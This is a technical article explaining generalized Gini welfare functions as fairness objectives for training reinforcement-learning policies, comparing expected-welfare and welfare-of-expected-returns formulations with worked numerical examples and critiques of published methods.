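# Training neural policies and reward aggregators with generalized Gini welfare objectives

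## The objective and the terms it needs

A generalized Gini welfare function (GGF) turns a list of utilities, one for each person affected by a decision, into a single score. It sorts the utilities from worst to best, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and adds the products. The weights decrease along the sorted list, so the worst-off person counts most. Weymark (1981) introduced the function in economics, in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, to compare income distributions. Machine learning researchers have since used it to train systems whose decisions affect several parties at once, such as a traffic light that serves four roads or a controller that divides bandwidth among sixteen computers. Training usually maximizes the sum or average of the parties' utilities, which can be at its highest even when one party does very badly.

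In training, a GGF can either score a policy, the rule a system follows in choosing its actions, or serve as a reward aggregator, a function that combines several users' rewards into the one number used for training. In both cases, a *user* is anyone or anything whose reward is one entry in the list of rewards. In one standard test problem, the users are two species of sea animal.

### The generalized Gini welfare function

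Write the utilities of $D$ users as $v = (v_1, \dots, v_D)$, and write $v_{(1)} \le v_{(2)} \le \dots \le v_{(D)}$ for the same numbers sorted from lowest to highest. The rank weights $w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_D > 0$ sum to one. Then

$$\mathrm{GGF}_w(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{D} w_k\, v_{(k)}.$$

If three users have utilities (6, 2, 4) and the rank weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), sorting the utilities in ascending order gives (2, 4, 6), and the score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.4. The mean is 4. If one unit moves from the first user to the second, the utilities become (5, 3, 4), the mean stays at 4, and the score rises to 3.7.

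Each weight applies to a position in the sorted list, not to a particular user. The second user has weight 0.5 here only because that user has the lowest utility.

Because the weights sum to one, a list in which everybody has 3.4 also scores 3.4. The score is therefore the amount that, if everybody had it, would be exactly as good as the unequal outcome. Bossert and Dutta (2018), in *The measurement of welfare change*, turn this amount into an inequality index by dividing it by the mean and subtracting the result from one. For (6, 2, 4) the index is 1 − 3.4/4 = 0.15.

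### What the weights secure

*Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) requires a fair solution to have three properties, each of which follows from a feature of the formula.

An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no available alternative makes some user better off without making another worse off. Raising one user's utility raises at least one entry of the sorted list and lowers none, even if the users' order changes. If the second user in the example goes from 2 to 5, the sorted list goes from (2, 4, 6) to (4, 5, 6). All the weights are positive, so the score goes up. An outcome with the highest available score must be Pareto-efficient, since any improvement on it would score higher.

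*Impartiality* means that users with the same characteristics get the same treatment. Sorting the utilities removes the information about which user has which, so (6, 2, 4) and (2, 4, 6) have the same score. This relies on the utilities being comparable. If a change of units multiplies the second user's utility by ten, (6, 2, 4) becomes (6, 20, 4), and the third user is now the worst off. In the wildlife problem of Siddique and colleagues, which concerns sea otters and the abalone they eat, the rewards are scaled population densities, and the scaling helps to determine which species counts as worse off. Whoever sets up the training therefore has to settle the units for the weights to be meaningful.

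*Equity* here means the Pigou-Dalton principle that a transfer from a better-off user to a worse-off one is an improvement if it is smaller than the gap between them. If the transfer leaves the users' order unchanged, moving an amount $\varepsilon$ from position $j$ down to position $i$ changes the score by $\varepsilon(w_i - w_j)$, which is positive because the weights decrease. In the example, moving one unit from the top to the bottom raises the score by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Larger transfers can make the two users swap places. Moving three units gives (3, 5, 4), which scores 3.7, the same as moving one. Moving two gives (4, 4, 4), which scores 4, the best possible for that total.

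Transfers that carry a user past some third user are easier to follow in another form of the same function. Let $L_k$ be the sum of the $k$ lowest utilities, and set $w_{D+1} = 0$. Then

$$\mathrm{GGF}_w(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{D} (w_k - w_{k+1})\, L_k.$$

For (6, 2, 4), the sums are 2, 6 and 12 and their coefficients are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, so the total is again 3.4. A Pigou-Dalton transfer raises at least one of these sums and lowers none, so it always increases the total.

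Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that maximizing the minimum utility, a seemingly simpler approach, satisfies neither the efficiency requirement nor the equity requirement. For example, the minimum of (6, 2, 4) is 2, and it stays at 2 if the first user's utility rises to 60 or if that user gives one unit to the third, which yields (5, 2, 5). The GGF score rises in both cases, from 3.4 to 3.5 in the second.

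Other welfare functions also have these properties, as Siddique and colleagues acknowledge. The GGF differs from them in being linear within a fixed ordering. The corresponding axiom in Weymark's work, which Bossert and Dutta restate, is called *weak independence of income source*: if two income lists are sorted from lowest to highest, adding the same list, also sorted from lowest to highest, to both does not change which is better. The drawback is that the function does not split into a sum of separate terms, one per user, so a user whom a decision does not affect can still influence it. With the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the list (2, 18, 0) scores 4.2 and (7, 10, 0) scores 4.1. If the third user has 20 instead of 0 in both, the scores become 10.4 and 10.5, so the ranking reverses even though the third user's utility is the same under either option.

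### Special cases, and how far the weights matter

The GGF belongs to the family of ordered weighted averages (OWAs), whose weights attach to sorted positions but need not decrease. Yager (1988), in *On ordered weighted averaging aggregation operators in multicriteria decisionmaking*, introduced the family for combining several criteria into one decision. A citation survey, *Ordered weighted averaging operators 1988-2014* (Emrouznejad and Marra, 2014), traces all later research on OWAs back to that paper. Yager placed OWAs between a logical "and", which requires every criterion to hold, and a logical "or", which requires only one. An OWA is the minimum when all the weight is on the lowest value and the maximum when it is all on the highest. The GGF's decreasing weights keep it between the minimum and the plain average.

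| Rank weights for three users | What they give | Score of (6, 2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | the average | 4.00 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | the example above | 3.40 |
| (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) | each weight half the one before | 3.14 |
| (5/9, 3/9, 1/9) | the ordinary Gini index | 3.11 |
| (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) | a step towards leximin | 2.22 |
| (1, 0, 0) | the minimum | 2.00 |

The average and the minimum are limits of the GGF but not strictly members of it. The average weights all users equally, so a transfer from a better-off user to a worse-off one doesn't raise the score. The minimum gives some users zero weight, so their gains don't count. The table includes halving weights because Siddique and colleagues use them in their experiments.

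*Leximin* compares two outcomes by their worst-off users, then by their second worst-off if those tie, and so on. The GGF approaches leximin as the ratio of each weight to the next grows without bound. Weng objects that leximin ranks (1, 1, …, 1) above (0, 100, …, 100), no matter how many users would get 100. With any fixed set of positive weights, large enough gains to other users can outweigh a loss to the worst-off. With three users, for example, (0, 100, 100) beats (1, 1, 1) as long as the first weight is below 0.99, so how steeply the weights must fall to imitate leximin depends on the range of the utilities.

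For the ordinary Gini index, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objective Bandits*, give the weights

$$w_k = \frac{2(D-k)+1}{D^2}.$$

When utilities are sorted from lowest to highest, the Gini index is one minus the ratio of the score to the mean. For (6, 2, 4), the score is 28/9 and the mean is 4, so the index is about 0.22. Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the same formula but sort costs from highest to lowest, and for that order the formula has the wrong sign. The score is then 44/9, which exceeds the mean, so the index is the ratio minus one.

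The choice of weights affects some comparisons but not others. A theorem by Bossert and Dutta about changes in welfare reduces to a simple test when both changes start from the same distribution. One list scores at least as high as another under every choice of rank weights exactly when each of its sums $L_k$ is at least as large. The sums are 3, 7 and 12 for (5, 3, 4) and 2, 6 and 12 for (6, 2, 4), so no rank weights could favour the second list. The sums for (9, 2, 4) are 2, 6 and 15, so its ranking against (5, 3, 4) depends on the weights. The weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) put (9, 2, 4) ahead by 4.0 to 3.7, while the Gini weights put (5, 3, 4) ahead by 3.56 to 3.44. Bossert and Dutta see no firm ethical reason to favour one member of the class over another, which is one motive for learning the weights from data.

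### The smallest of many weighted sums

There is a way to write the GGF without any sorting. Hand out the rank weights to the users in every possible order, compute the ordinary weighted sum each time, and keep the smallest result. For (6, 2, 4) there are six orders:

| Weight on user 1 | Weight on user 2 | Weight on user 3 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
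| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | **3.4** |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 |

In symbols, with $\sigma$ running over all the reorderings of the weights,

$$\mathrm{GGF}_w(v) = \min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{D} w_{\sigma(i)}\, v_i.$$

If the better-off of two users has the larger weight, swapping their weights lowers the sum by the difference in weights times the difference in utilities. No such swap remains once the largest weight is on the lowest utility, the next largest on the next lowest, and so on, so this assignment gives the smallest sum, which is the GGF. In practice, the GGF is computed by sorting the utilities, since sixteen users have about 21 trillion possible orders. Writing it as a minimum over all orders is useful because of what that implies about the shape of the function.

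The GGF is concave because it is the minimum of several weighted sums, each linear in the utilities. This means that the score of a mixture of two lists is at least the same mixture of their scores. For example, (6, 2, 4) and (2, 6, 4) both score 3.4, and their midpoint (4, 4, 4) scores 4. The GGF is also piecewise linear. As long as the order of the users does not change, it is a plain weighted sum, and its slopes are the users' weights. At (6, 2, 4), these are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The slopes jump where two users tie, which complicates gradient-based training.

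All of this depends on the weights decreasing. An OWA with weights (0, 0, 1) is the maximum, which is convex, while the minimum over reorderings would give the smallest value.

When the entries are costs, such as waiting times or wear on battery cells, the largest cost belongs to the worst-off user. The costs are therefore sorted from highest to lowest, and the function is the *maximum* over reorderings, which is convex and which training minimizes. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this version the generalized Gini index (GGI), but Weng uses the same name for the utility version. For costs of (6, 2, 4), the cost version equals 4.6, the largest sum in the table. Negating the costs, applying the GGF and negating the result gives the same number. Siddique and colleagues use this approach for traffic by making the rewards negative waiting times. Code that sorts costs from lowest to highest and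 then minimizes puts the largest weight on the best-off user, and so favours inequality.

### Policies, returns and critics

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the *state* of its surroundings, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* and moves to a new state. An *episode* is a run from a starting state to an end. A *policy* maps each state to one action (deterministic) or to a probability for each action (stochastic). A *policy network* is a neural network that outputs the action or the probabilities, and training adjusts its parameters.

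With several users the reward at step $t$ is a *reward vector* $R_t$ with one component per user. The traffic controller of Siddique and colleagues receives four numbers at every step, one for each road. A user's *return* is the total of that user's rewards over the episode, usually with *discounting*: the reward at step $t$ counts $\gamma^{t-1}$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The list of the users' returns is the *return vector*,

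$$\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} R_t.$$

The vector of returns differs from episode to episode because the environment is partly random and the policy may be too. Averaging it over episodes gives the expected returns $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$, with one number per user. Siddique and colleagues train the policy to maximize $\mathrm{GGF}_w(J(\pi))$.

Most of the methods in later sections also train a second network, the *critic*, which predicts the future return from a given state. The *advantage* of an action is the return after taking it minus the policy's average return from the same state. With several users, the critic's prediction and the advantage are both vectors. If the policy's average from some state is (6, 2, 4) and one action leads to (5, 3, 4), the advantage of that action is (−1, 1, 0). The components sum to zero, so training on the plain sum would not reinforce the action.

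In one of Siddique and colleagues' algorithms, the value-predicting network keeps one output per user, and the sorting comes afterwards. They rule out having this network predict the GGF itself because that would prevent *bootstrapping*, the practice of training a prediction for one state on the reward just received plus the network's own prediction for the next state. Bootstrapping requires quantities that add up over time, as each user's returns do but welfare scores do not. For example, if the first part of an episode brings (6, 0, 0) and the rest brings (0, 2, 4), the two parts score 1.2 and 1.4, while the whole scores 3.4.

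## Deciding what to average before sorting

A policy's returns vary from one episode to the next, so a training objective built on a GGF has to average somewhere, and averaging before the sort gives a different objective from averaging after it. Write $G$ for the return vector of a single episode. The same rank weights then yield three objectives:

- *welfare of expected returns*, $\mathrm{GGF}_w(\mathbb{E}[G])$, which averages each user's return over episodes and sorts the averages;
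- *expected welfare*, $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{GGF}_w(G)]$, which sorts each episode's returns and averages the scores;
- *per-step welfare*, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\,\mathrm{GGF}_w(R_t)\big]$, which sorts the rewards of every step and adds up the scores.

Suppose there are two users, the rank weights are (2/3, 1/3) and there is no discounting. A lottery policy returns (10, 0) in half its episodes and (0, 10) in the other half. Its expected returns are (5, 5), so its welfare of expected returns is 5. But each episode has a welfare of 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 10 = 3.33, so the policy's expected welfare is 3.33. A steady policy that always returns (4, 4) scores 4 on both objectives, which puts it below the lottery on welfare of expected returns but above it on expected welfare.

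Per-step welfare distinguishes between policies that the other two objectives score equally. If the return of (4, 4) arrives as (4, 0) in one step and (0, 4) in the next, each step scores 1.33 and the total is 2.67, even though both users end with 4.

| Policy | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare | Per-step welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chance, in one step | 5.00 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
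| (4, 4) in one step | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| (4, 0), then (0, 4) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.67 |

Per-step welfare is convenient because it turns the reward vector into one number immediately, so any standard algorithm can be applied. It suits cases where later gains cannot make up for a bad moment. In other cases it penalizes taking turns, which is a problem for traffic lights because they can do little other than alternate between directions. Chadès and colleagues, who published the wildlife model in 2012, used a limiting case of per-step welfare. Siddique and colleagues report that the reward at each step in that work was the smaller of the two species' components.

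In multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies reward vectors, welfare of expected returns is an instance of *scalarised expected returns* (SER), and expected welfare is an instance of *expected scalarised returns* (ESR). *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) lists all three placements of the utility function and notes that they coincide when the function is linear. The choice therefore makes no difference when welfare is a plain average over users.

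### How far apart the objectives can be

Writing the GGF as a minimum over reorderings gives the relation between them. In any one episode, $\mathrm{GGF}_w(G) \le \sum_i w_{\sigma(i)} G_i$ for every reordering $\sigma$ of the weights, because the GGF is the smallest of these sums. Averaging both sides over episodes gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{GGF}_w(G)] \le \sum_i w_{\sigma(i)}\, \mathbb{E}[G_i].$$

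This holds for every $\sigma$, including the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, and there the right-hand side is the welfare of expected returns. The same argument, with the steps of an episode in place of the episodes, covers per-step welfare. Altogether,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\mathrm{GGF}_w(R_t)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{GGF}_w(G)] \;\le\; \mathrm{GGF}_w(\mathbb{E}[G]).$$

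The right-hand inequality is Jensen's inequality for a concave function. It becomes an equality exactly when a single ranking of the users, from worst to best off, fits every episode, where tied users can be ranked in either order. If half the episodes return (10, 0) and half return (4, 2), the second user always comes last, and both objectives equal 3. The objectives are also equal when both the policy and the environment are deterministic, since every episode from a given start is then the same.

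When returns are never negative, expected welfare is at least $D w_D$ times the welfare of expected returns, where $w_D$ is the smallest weight. This follows because the score of any list is at least $w_D$ times its total and at most its total divided by $D$. For the weights (2/3, 1/3) the factor is 2/3, and the lottery meets this bound exactly, with an expected welfare of 3.33 and a welfare of expected returns of 5. For sixteen users and weights that halve at each rank, the factor is 16/65,535, or about 0.0002, which is too small to be useful in practice.

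### Fairness over the long run, or within every episode

*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) bases the choice on how often a user experiences the policy, using SER if the user's utility comes from many executions and ESR if it comes from one. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment plan, where each patient weighs the chance of a cure against side effects and does not care about the average over other patients. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) likewise recommends ESR for critical applications such as cancer detection, where every episode matters.

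With several users, the choice also depends on whether the same people are present in every episode. Welfare of expected returns lets a good episode make up for a bad one, which is reasonable if they are. Drivers who use the same four roads every day may accept a long wait on Monday in return for a short one on Tuesday. If each episode involves new people, the gain goes to someone else, and the users are equal only in their chances beforehand.

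*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an early example of how far SER and ESR can diverge. One policy's expected returns are one and a half times another's on both objectives, so it ranks higher under SER. But its scalarized return is zero in every episode, so it ranks lower under ESR.

Cases like this led Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) to choose expected welfare in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They did not want to call a policy fair if it is fair only on average and unfair in every episode. Their example compares a lottery between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a guaranteed return just below (0.5, 0.5). They use Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the users' utilities, which is zero whenever one user has nothing. The lottery therefore scores 0.5 on its expected returns but 0 in every episode. Under a GGF with weights (2/3, 1/3),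 each episode would score 0.33, so the lottery would receive a smaller penalty.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* that expected welfare cannot ensure fairness, because the welfare function is nonlinear, and that the proper goal is welfare of expected returns. Nonlinearity explains why the two objectives differ, but it does not by itself show which is better. Expected welfare does have a related weakness, which is that it gives no credit for rotating the losses. A policy that returns (10, 0) in every episode has an expected welfare of 3.33, the same as the lottery, whereas welfare of expected returns is 3.33 for that policy and 5 for the lottery. Someone who cares about fairness both within each episode and on average across episodes has to report both measures.

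Expected welfare also depends on how long an episode lasts. If an episode contains two independent rounds of the lottery instead of one, a quarter of episodes return (20, 0), a quarter (0, 20) and half (10, 10). Expected welfare per round rises from 3.33 to 4.17, above the steady policy's 4. With a hundred rounds it is about 4.87. Episode length is often chosen for convenience in simulation, but under expected welfare it sets the period within which a user's low rewards can be offset by high rewards at other times. In the wildlife experiments of 2020, an episode lasted 3,650 steps, or ten years, so even expected welfare would have allowed a good year to offset an earlier bad one for the same species.

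### Random choices, memory and the starting state

According to *AETDICE* (2026), the SER and ESR objectives also call for different policy structures and methods because a nonlinear function and an expectation do not commute.

Under welfare of expected returns, a random policy can beat every deterministic one. If an episode consists of one choice among (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the best deterministic policy takes (4, 4) and scores 4, while a coin flip between the other two actions scores 5. Under expected welfare the coin flip has no advantage, because a mixture of actions scores the average of their separate scores. Anyone who trains a stochastic policy for welfare of expected returns should also sample from it during testing. Some evaluation code always takes the most probable action, which would turn a lottery that slightly favors (10, 0) into a policy that always returns (10, 0).

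A policy for this objective needs randomness but no memory. A *stationary* policy applies the same rule at every step and looks only at the current state. In 2020, Siddique and colleagues proved that some stationary stochastic policy is always among the best, even compared with policies that use the whole history (their Lemma 3.1). For discounted rewards the argument runs through visit frequencies. Let $d(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times a policy is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$. Each user's expected return is the sum of $d(s,a)$ times that user's reward, so the frequencies fix the score completely. For any policy, however complicated, the stationary policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

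$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{d(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} d(s,a')}$$

has the same frequencies, and hence the same score.

The problem is also convex in these frequencies, because a GGF is concave and the expected returns are linear in $d$. If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, linear programming can solve it, as Ogryczak, Perny and Weng showed in 2013. This convexity does not carry over to the parameters of a neural network.

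Maximizing expected welfare requires memory, as an example from Fan and colleagues shows. Chance first gives one unit of reward to one of $n$ users. The policy then reaches a state that looks the same whoever received it, and chooses one user to leave out while all the others get one unit. With memory, the policy leaves out the user who already has a unit, and everybody ends with exactly one. Without memory, it picks that user with probability $1/n$, and otherwise somebody ends with nothing, so its expected Nash welfare is $1/n$ instead of 1. Under a GGF with two users and weights (2/3, 1/3), expected welfare is 0.83 without memory and 1 with it. The welfare of expected returns is 1 with or without memory, because leaving out a user at random gives each user an expected return of 1.

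Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, adopt welfare of expected returns and argue that history-dependent policies improve fairness. Their proposition states only that some history-dependent policy does at least as well as every stationary one, which is compatible with the lemma of 2020. In their example, the weights are (0.8, 0.2) and the users have already collected (10, 0). An action worth (0, 10) brings the totals to (10, 10), which scores 10, while an action worth (5, 5) brings them to (15, 5), which scores 7. Judged on future reward alone, the actions score 2 and 5, so the second is chosen even though it leads to the lower total score. The example is a good argument for considering past reward when choosing an action. It does not show that history-dependent policies do better than stationary ones, since a stationary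 policy that always takes the first action in that state also reaches (10, 10).

Under welfare of expected returns, the best action in a state can depend on where the episode began. Suppose that the first state offers a single action worth (6, 0), and that it leads to a second state with a choice between (0, 6) and (3, 3), after which the episode ends. With weights (2/3, 1/3):

| Start | Choosing (0, 6) in the second state | Choosing (3, 3) in the second state |
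|---|---|---|
| First state | total (6, 6), score **6** | total (9, 3), score 5 |
| Second state | total (0, 6), score 2 | total (3, 3), score **3** |

Siddique and colleagues give a three-state example of the same kind with weights (5/9, 4/9), adapted from Ogryczak and colleagues. A controller that reconsiders its plan on reaching the second state has a reason to abandon it. Decision theorists call this *dynamic inconsistency*.

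Ordinary dynamic programming finds the best action in the last states, then works backwards and reuses those answers. This relies on the remainder of a best plan also being a best plan. In this example, it would choose (3, 3) in the second state and never find the plan that scores 6. A change in the distribution of starting states between training and use can also change which policy is best, even if nothing else about the environment changes.

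### From discounted to average reward

The dependence on the starting state disappears if each user's utility is the long-run average reward per step. This requires the environment to be *weakly communicating*, which means that some policy can reach any state from any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Average reward is also a more natural measure for a system that runs indefinitely. However, most deep reinforcement learning algorithms need discounting, so the question is how much a system loses by training on discounted returns when the goal is average reward.

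In the paper of 2020, Siddique and colleagues bound the loss. Let $\mu_1$ be the vector of average rewards under the policy with the best GGF of average rewards, and $\mu_\gamma$ the same vector under the policy with the best GGF of discounted returns. Then

$$\mathrm{GGF}_w(\mu_\gamma) \ge \mathrm{GGF}_w(\mu_1) - \overline{R}\,(1-\gamma)\big[\rho(\gamma,\sigma_1) + \rho(\gamma,\sigma_\gamma)\big], \qquad \rho(\gamma,\sigma) = \frac{\sigma}{\gamma - (1-\gamma)\sigma}.$$

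Here $\overline{R}$ measures the size of the rewards, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_\gamma$ measure roughly how long each policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Formally, $\sigma$ is the spectral radius (the largest absolute eigenvalue) of the Drazin inverse of $I - P$, where $P$ is the policy's transition matrix and the Drazin inverse is a type of generalized inverse. The bound applies when $\gamma$ exceeds $\sigma/(\sigma+1)$ for both policies. The loss shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, more slowly for policies that take long to settle.

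If both constants are 10, the bound on the loss is about 0.22 times $\overline{R}$ at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.02 times $\overline{R}$ at $\gamma = 0.999$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is uninformative if both constants are 50, because it is about twice $\overline{R}$, and it no longer applies if both are 100.

The proof writes the GGF as a minimum over reorderings of the weights. Fixing one reordering turns the reward vector into a single reward. For such a reward, $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted return equals the average reward plus a correction for the settling-in period, and the bound adds up the corrections for the two policies. But the proof replaces the norm of a matrix with its spectral radius, which can be smaller, so it establishes the printed constants only when the two are equal. Using the norm throughout gives a valid but weaker bound. $\overline{R}$ is a matrix norm that, on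 its usual definition, adds up a user's rewards over all states, so it grows with the number of states.

The bound is therefore better evidence that the loss vanishes than of its size at a given discount factor. The traffic experiment is more informative about the size. Policies trained there with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.99999 had very similar GGF scores.

### What GGF-DQN optimizes

A deep Q-network (DQN) predicts, for each action in a state, the return that will follow, and learns by bootstrapping. The value that it trains towards, its *target*, assumes the best action in the next state. GGF-DQN, the algorithm in which Siddique and colleagues keep one output per user, chooses that action by its welfare:

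$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \mathrm{GGF}_w\big(r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward vector, $s'$ the next state and $Q$ a vector of predicted returns. The GGF comes in only when the algorithm compares actions, and the target itself remains a vector.

This rule chooses $a^*$ separately for each next state that occurs. To optimize the welfare of expected returns, the algorithm would have to average over the possible next states before applying the GGF, which the paper describes as hard to compute. GGF-DQN instead optimizes an expectation of GGFs, which is a lower bound on the intended objective by Jensen's inequality.

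The difference can change the policy. Suppose an action gives no reward and leads with equal probability to one of two states. The first offers a choice between (10, 0) and (4, 4), and the second between (0, 10) and (4, 4). With weights (2/3, 1/3) and no discounting, the rule selects (4, 4) in both states because its welfare is 4, compared with 3.33 for the unequal option, and the network learns to predict (4, 4) for the action. A policy that chose the unequal option in each state would have expected returns of (5, 5).

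Jensen's inequality accounts for randomness in the next state but not for reward collected earlier in the episode. The target includes only the latest reward. In the example with the two starting points, the target for the first state is based on choosing (0, 6) next, because (6, 0) plus (0, 6) scores best, so the network predicts (6, 6). If the policy then chooses actions by the GGF of the network's predictions alone, it takes (3, 3) in the second state, and the episode returns (9, 3), which scores 5 instead of the predicted 6.

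GGF-DQN also learns deterministic policies, so it cannot deliberately randomize its actions. It still had higher GGF scores than ordinary DQN in the wildlife and traffic experiments, but policy-gradient methods optimize the welfare of expected returns more directly because they can learn action probabilities.

### Expected welfare as an ordinary single-reward problem

For expected welfare, an exact remedy is to add the *accrued reward*, the reward vector collected so far in the episode, to the state. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment* gives an example of why a policy needs this information. The last decision of an episode is whether to give one unit to the first user or the second. If the users have accrued (10, 2), giving the unit to the second user produces (10, 3), which scores 5.33 with weights (2/3, 1/3), while giving it to the first produces (11, 2), which scores 5. If they have accrued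 (2, 10), giving it to the first user is better. A policy whose only input is the state of the environment cannot distinguish these two cases.

With the accrued vector $A_t$ in the state, Siddique and colleagues define a single reward for each step, namely the welfare that the step adds:

$$\tilde r_t = \mathrm{GGF}_w(A_t + R_t) - \mathrm{GGF}_w(A_t).$$

Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the GGF of the final total, since the GGF of zero is zero. The expected sum of these rewards is therefore the expected welfare. When (4, 0) comes before (0, 4), the two steps earn 1.33 and 2.67, for a total of 4. The second step earns more because its reward goes to the user who is behind. Per-step welfare would have given 1.33 for each step.

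The new problem has one reward and a state that contains everything relevant, so dynamic programming works again and any standard algorithm applies. With discounting, each step adds $\gamma^{t-1}R_t$ to $A_t$ instead of $R_t$, and the state must also include the current value of the discount. The algorithm must not discount $\tilde r_t$ again, or the terms no longer cancel. The training rule in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment* applies a discount factor to later values of $\tilde r_t$, so it matches the theorem only when that factor is 1.

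Maximizing the expected welfare of returns requires a larger state, with one more number for each user, and the number of possible accrued vectors can grow very fast with the length of the episode. Fan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare in every problem, even if all the problems are deterministic. In their proof, the policy hands out indivisible items one by one. The proof does not cover the GGF, but if two users agree on the value of each item, maximizing the GGF in the same set-up means splitting a list of numbers as evenly as possible, which is a well-known hard problem (partition). Maximizing the welfare of expected returns avoids this difficulty, because assigning each item by coin flip gives both users the same expected total.

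Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a table of predicted return vectors for each state and action. The table doesn't include accrued reward, which the algorithm uses only when choosing an action. It picks the action with the highest welfare of accrued plus predicted reward. The table provably converges, but the resulting policy isn't guaranteed to be optimal. In two simulated grid worlds, a taxi service and a resource-gathering task, the algorithm achieved higher Nash welfare than a memoryless policy that used the same table. This suggests that much of the benefit of memory comes from using it when choosing actions.

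*Inference-Time Policy Alignment* uses the accrued-reward construction to steer a policy without changing its parameters. Its stated goal is to maximize the welfare of expected returns, and its Theorem 4.1 claims that maximizing the sum of the $\tilde r_t$ is equivalent. The proof instead shows equivalence to maximizing expected welfare, the objective for which the paper criticizes Fan and colleagues. The two objectives agree when one ranking of the users fits every episode, as when the same species is always the scarcer one. Otherwise the method can prefer the steady (4, 4) to the lottery, even though the lottery has the higher welfare of expected returns. Expected welfare is still a lower bound on the welfare of expected returns, so raising it raises that bound.

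The experiments in that paper average the return vectors over test episodes and then apply the GGF, so they measure the stated goal, not the quantity the method optimizes. The 2020 scores use the same order, with 50 test runs per trained policy. Fan and colleagues instead compute Nash welfare within each run and then average. Readers comparing results across papers have to check this order first, because the lottery alone scores 5 when returns are averaged before applying the GGF and 3.33 when the GGF is applied first.

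## Computing the policy gradient through the sort

Training by gradient ascent requires the gradient of the welfare score with respect to the policy network's parameters. Computing the score involves sorting the users, and their order stays fixed as the parameters change until two users swap places. Writing the GGF as a minimum over reorderings gives a usable gradient both while the order is fixed and where it changes.

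### The slope of the sorted sum

Let $v$ be a list of returns, and let $\sigma^*$ be a reordering of the weights that attains the minimum at $v$. At any other list $u$, the GGF is the smallest of all the weighted sums, so it cannot exceed the sum that uses $\sigma^*$:

$$\mathrm{GGF}_w(u) \;\le\; \sum_i w_{\sigma^*(i)}\,u_i \;=\; \mathrm{GGF}_w(v) + \sum_i w_{\sigma^*(i)}\,(u_i - v_i).$$

The right-hand side is a flat surface that touches the GGF at $v$ and never lies below it. Its slopes $w_{\sigma^*(i)}$ form a *subgradient*, a set of slopes that can stand in for the gradient even at a kink. (For concave functions some textbooks say *supergradient*.)

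If no two users tie at $v$, only one reordering attains the minimum, and the same one attains it at every list close enough to $v$. The GGF is then exactly that weighted sum in the neighbourhood of $v$, and the subgradient is the ordinary gradient:

$$g_i = w_{\mathrm{rank}(i)},$$

where rank 1 is the worst-off user. With the rank weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the users of (6, 2, 4) have ranks (3, 1, 2), so $g$ = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Raising the second user from 2 to 2.1 raises the score from 3.40 to 3.45, which is 0.5 times the change.

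These slopes depend only on the order of the users' returns. The returns (4.01, 3.99, 4) give the same $g$ as (6, 2, 4), although the first three are almost equal. Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare the GGF with α-fairness, a sum of concave functions of the users' returns. Its slope for a user with return $J_i$ is $J_i^{-\alpha}$, which, unlike the GGF's slopes, changes gradually with the return and does not jump at a tie.

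### From one gradient per user to one advantage

By the chain rule, the gradient of the welfare score with respect to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{GGF}_w(J(\theta)) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} g_i\, \nabla_\theta J_i(\theta),$$

which is the form Siddique and colleagues gave in 2020. Each $\nabla_\theta J_i$ is the gradient of a single expected return, and reinforcement learning has a standard way to estimate it. Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal (2021), in *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm*, write out the steps for a general concave function of several returns.

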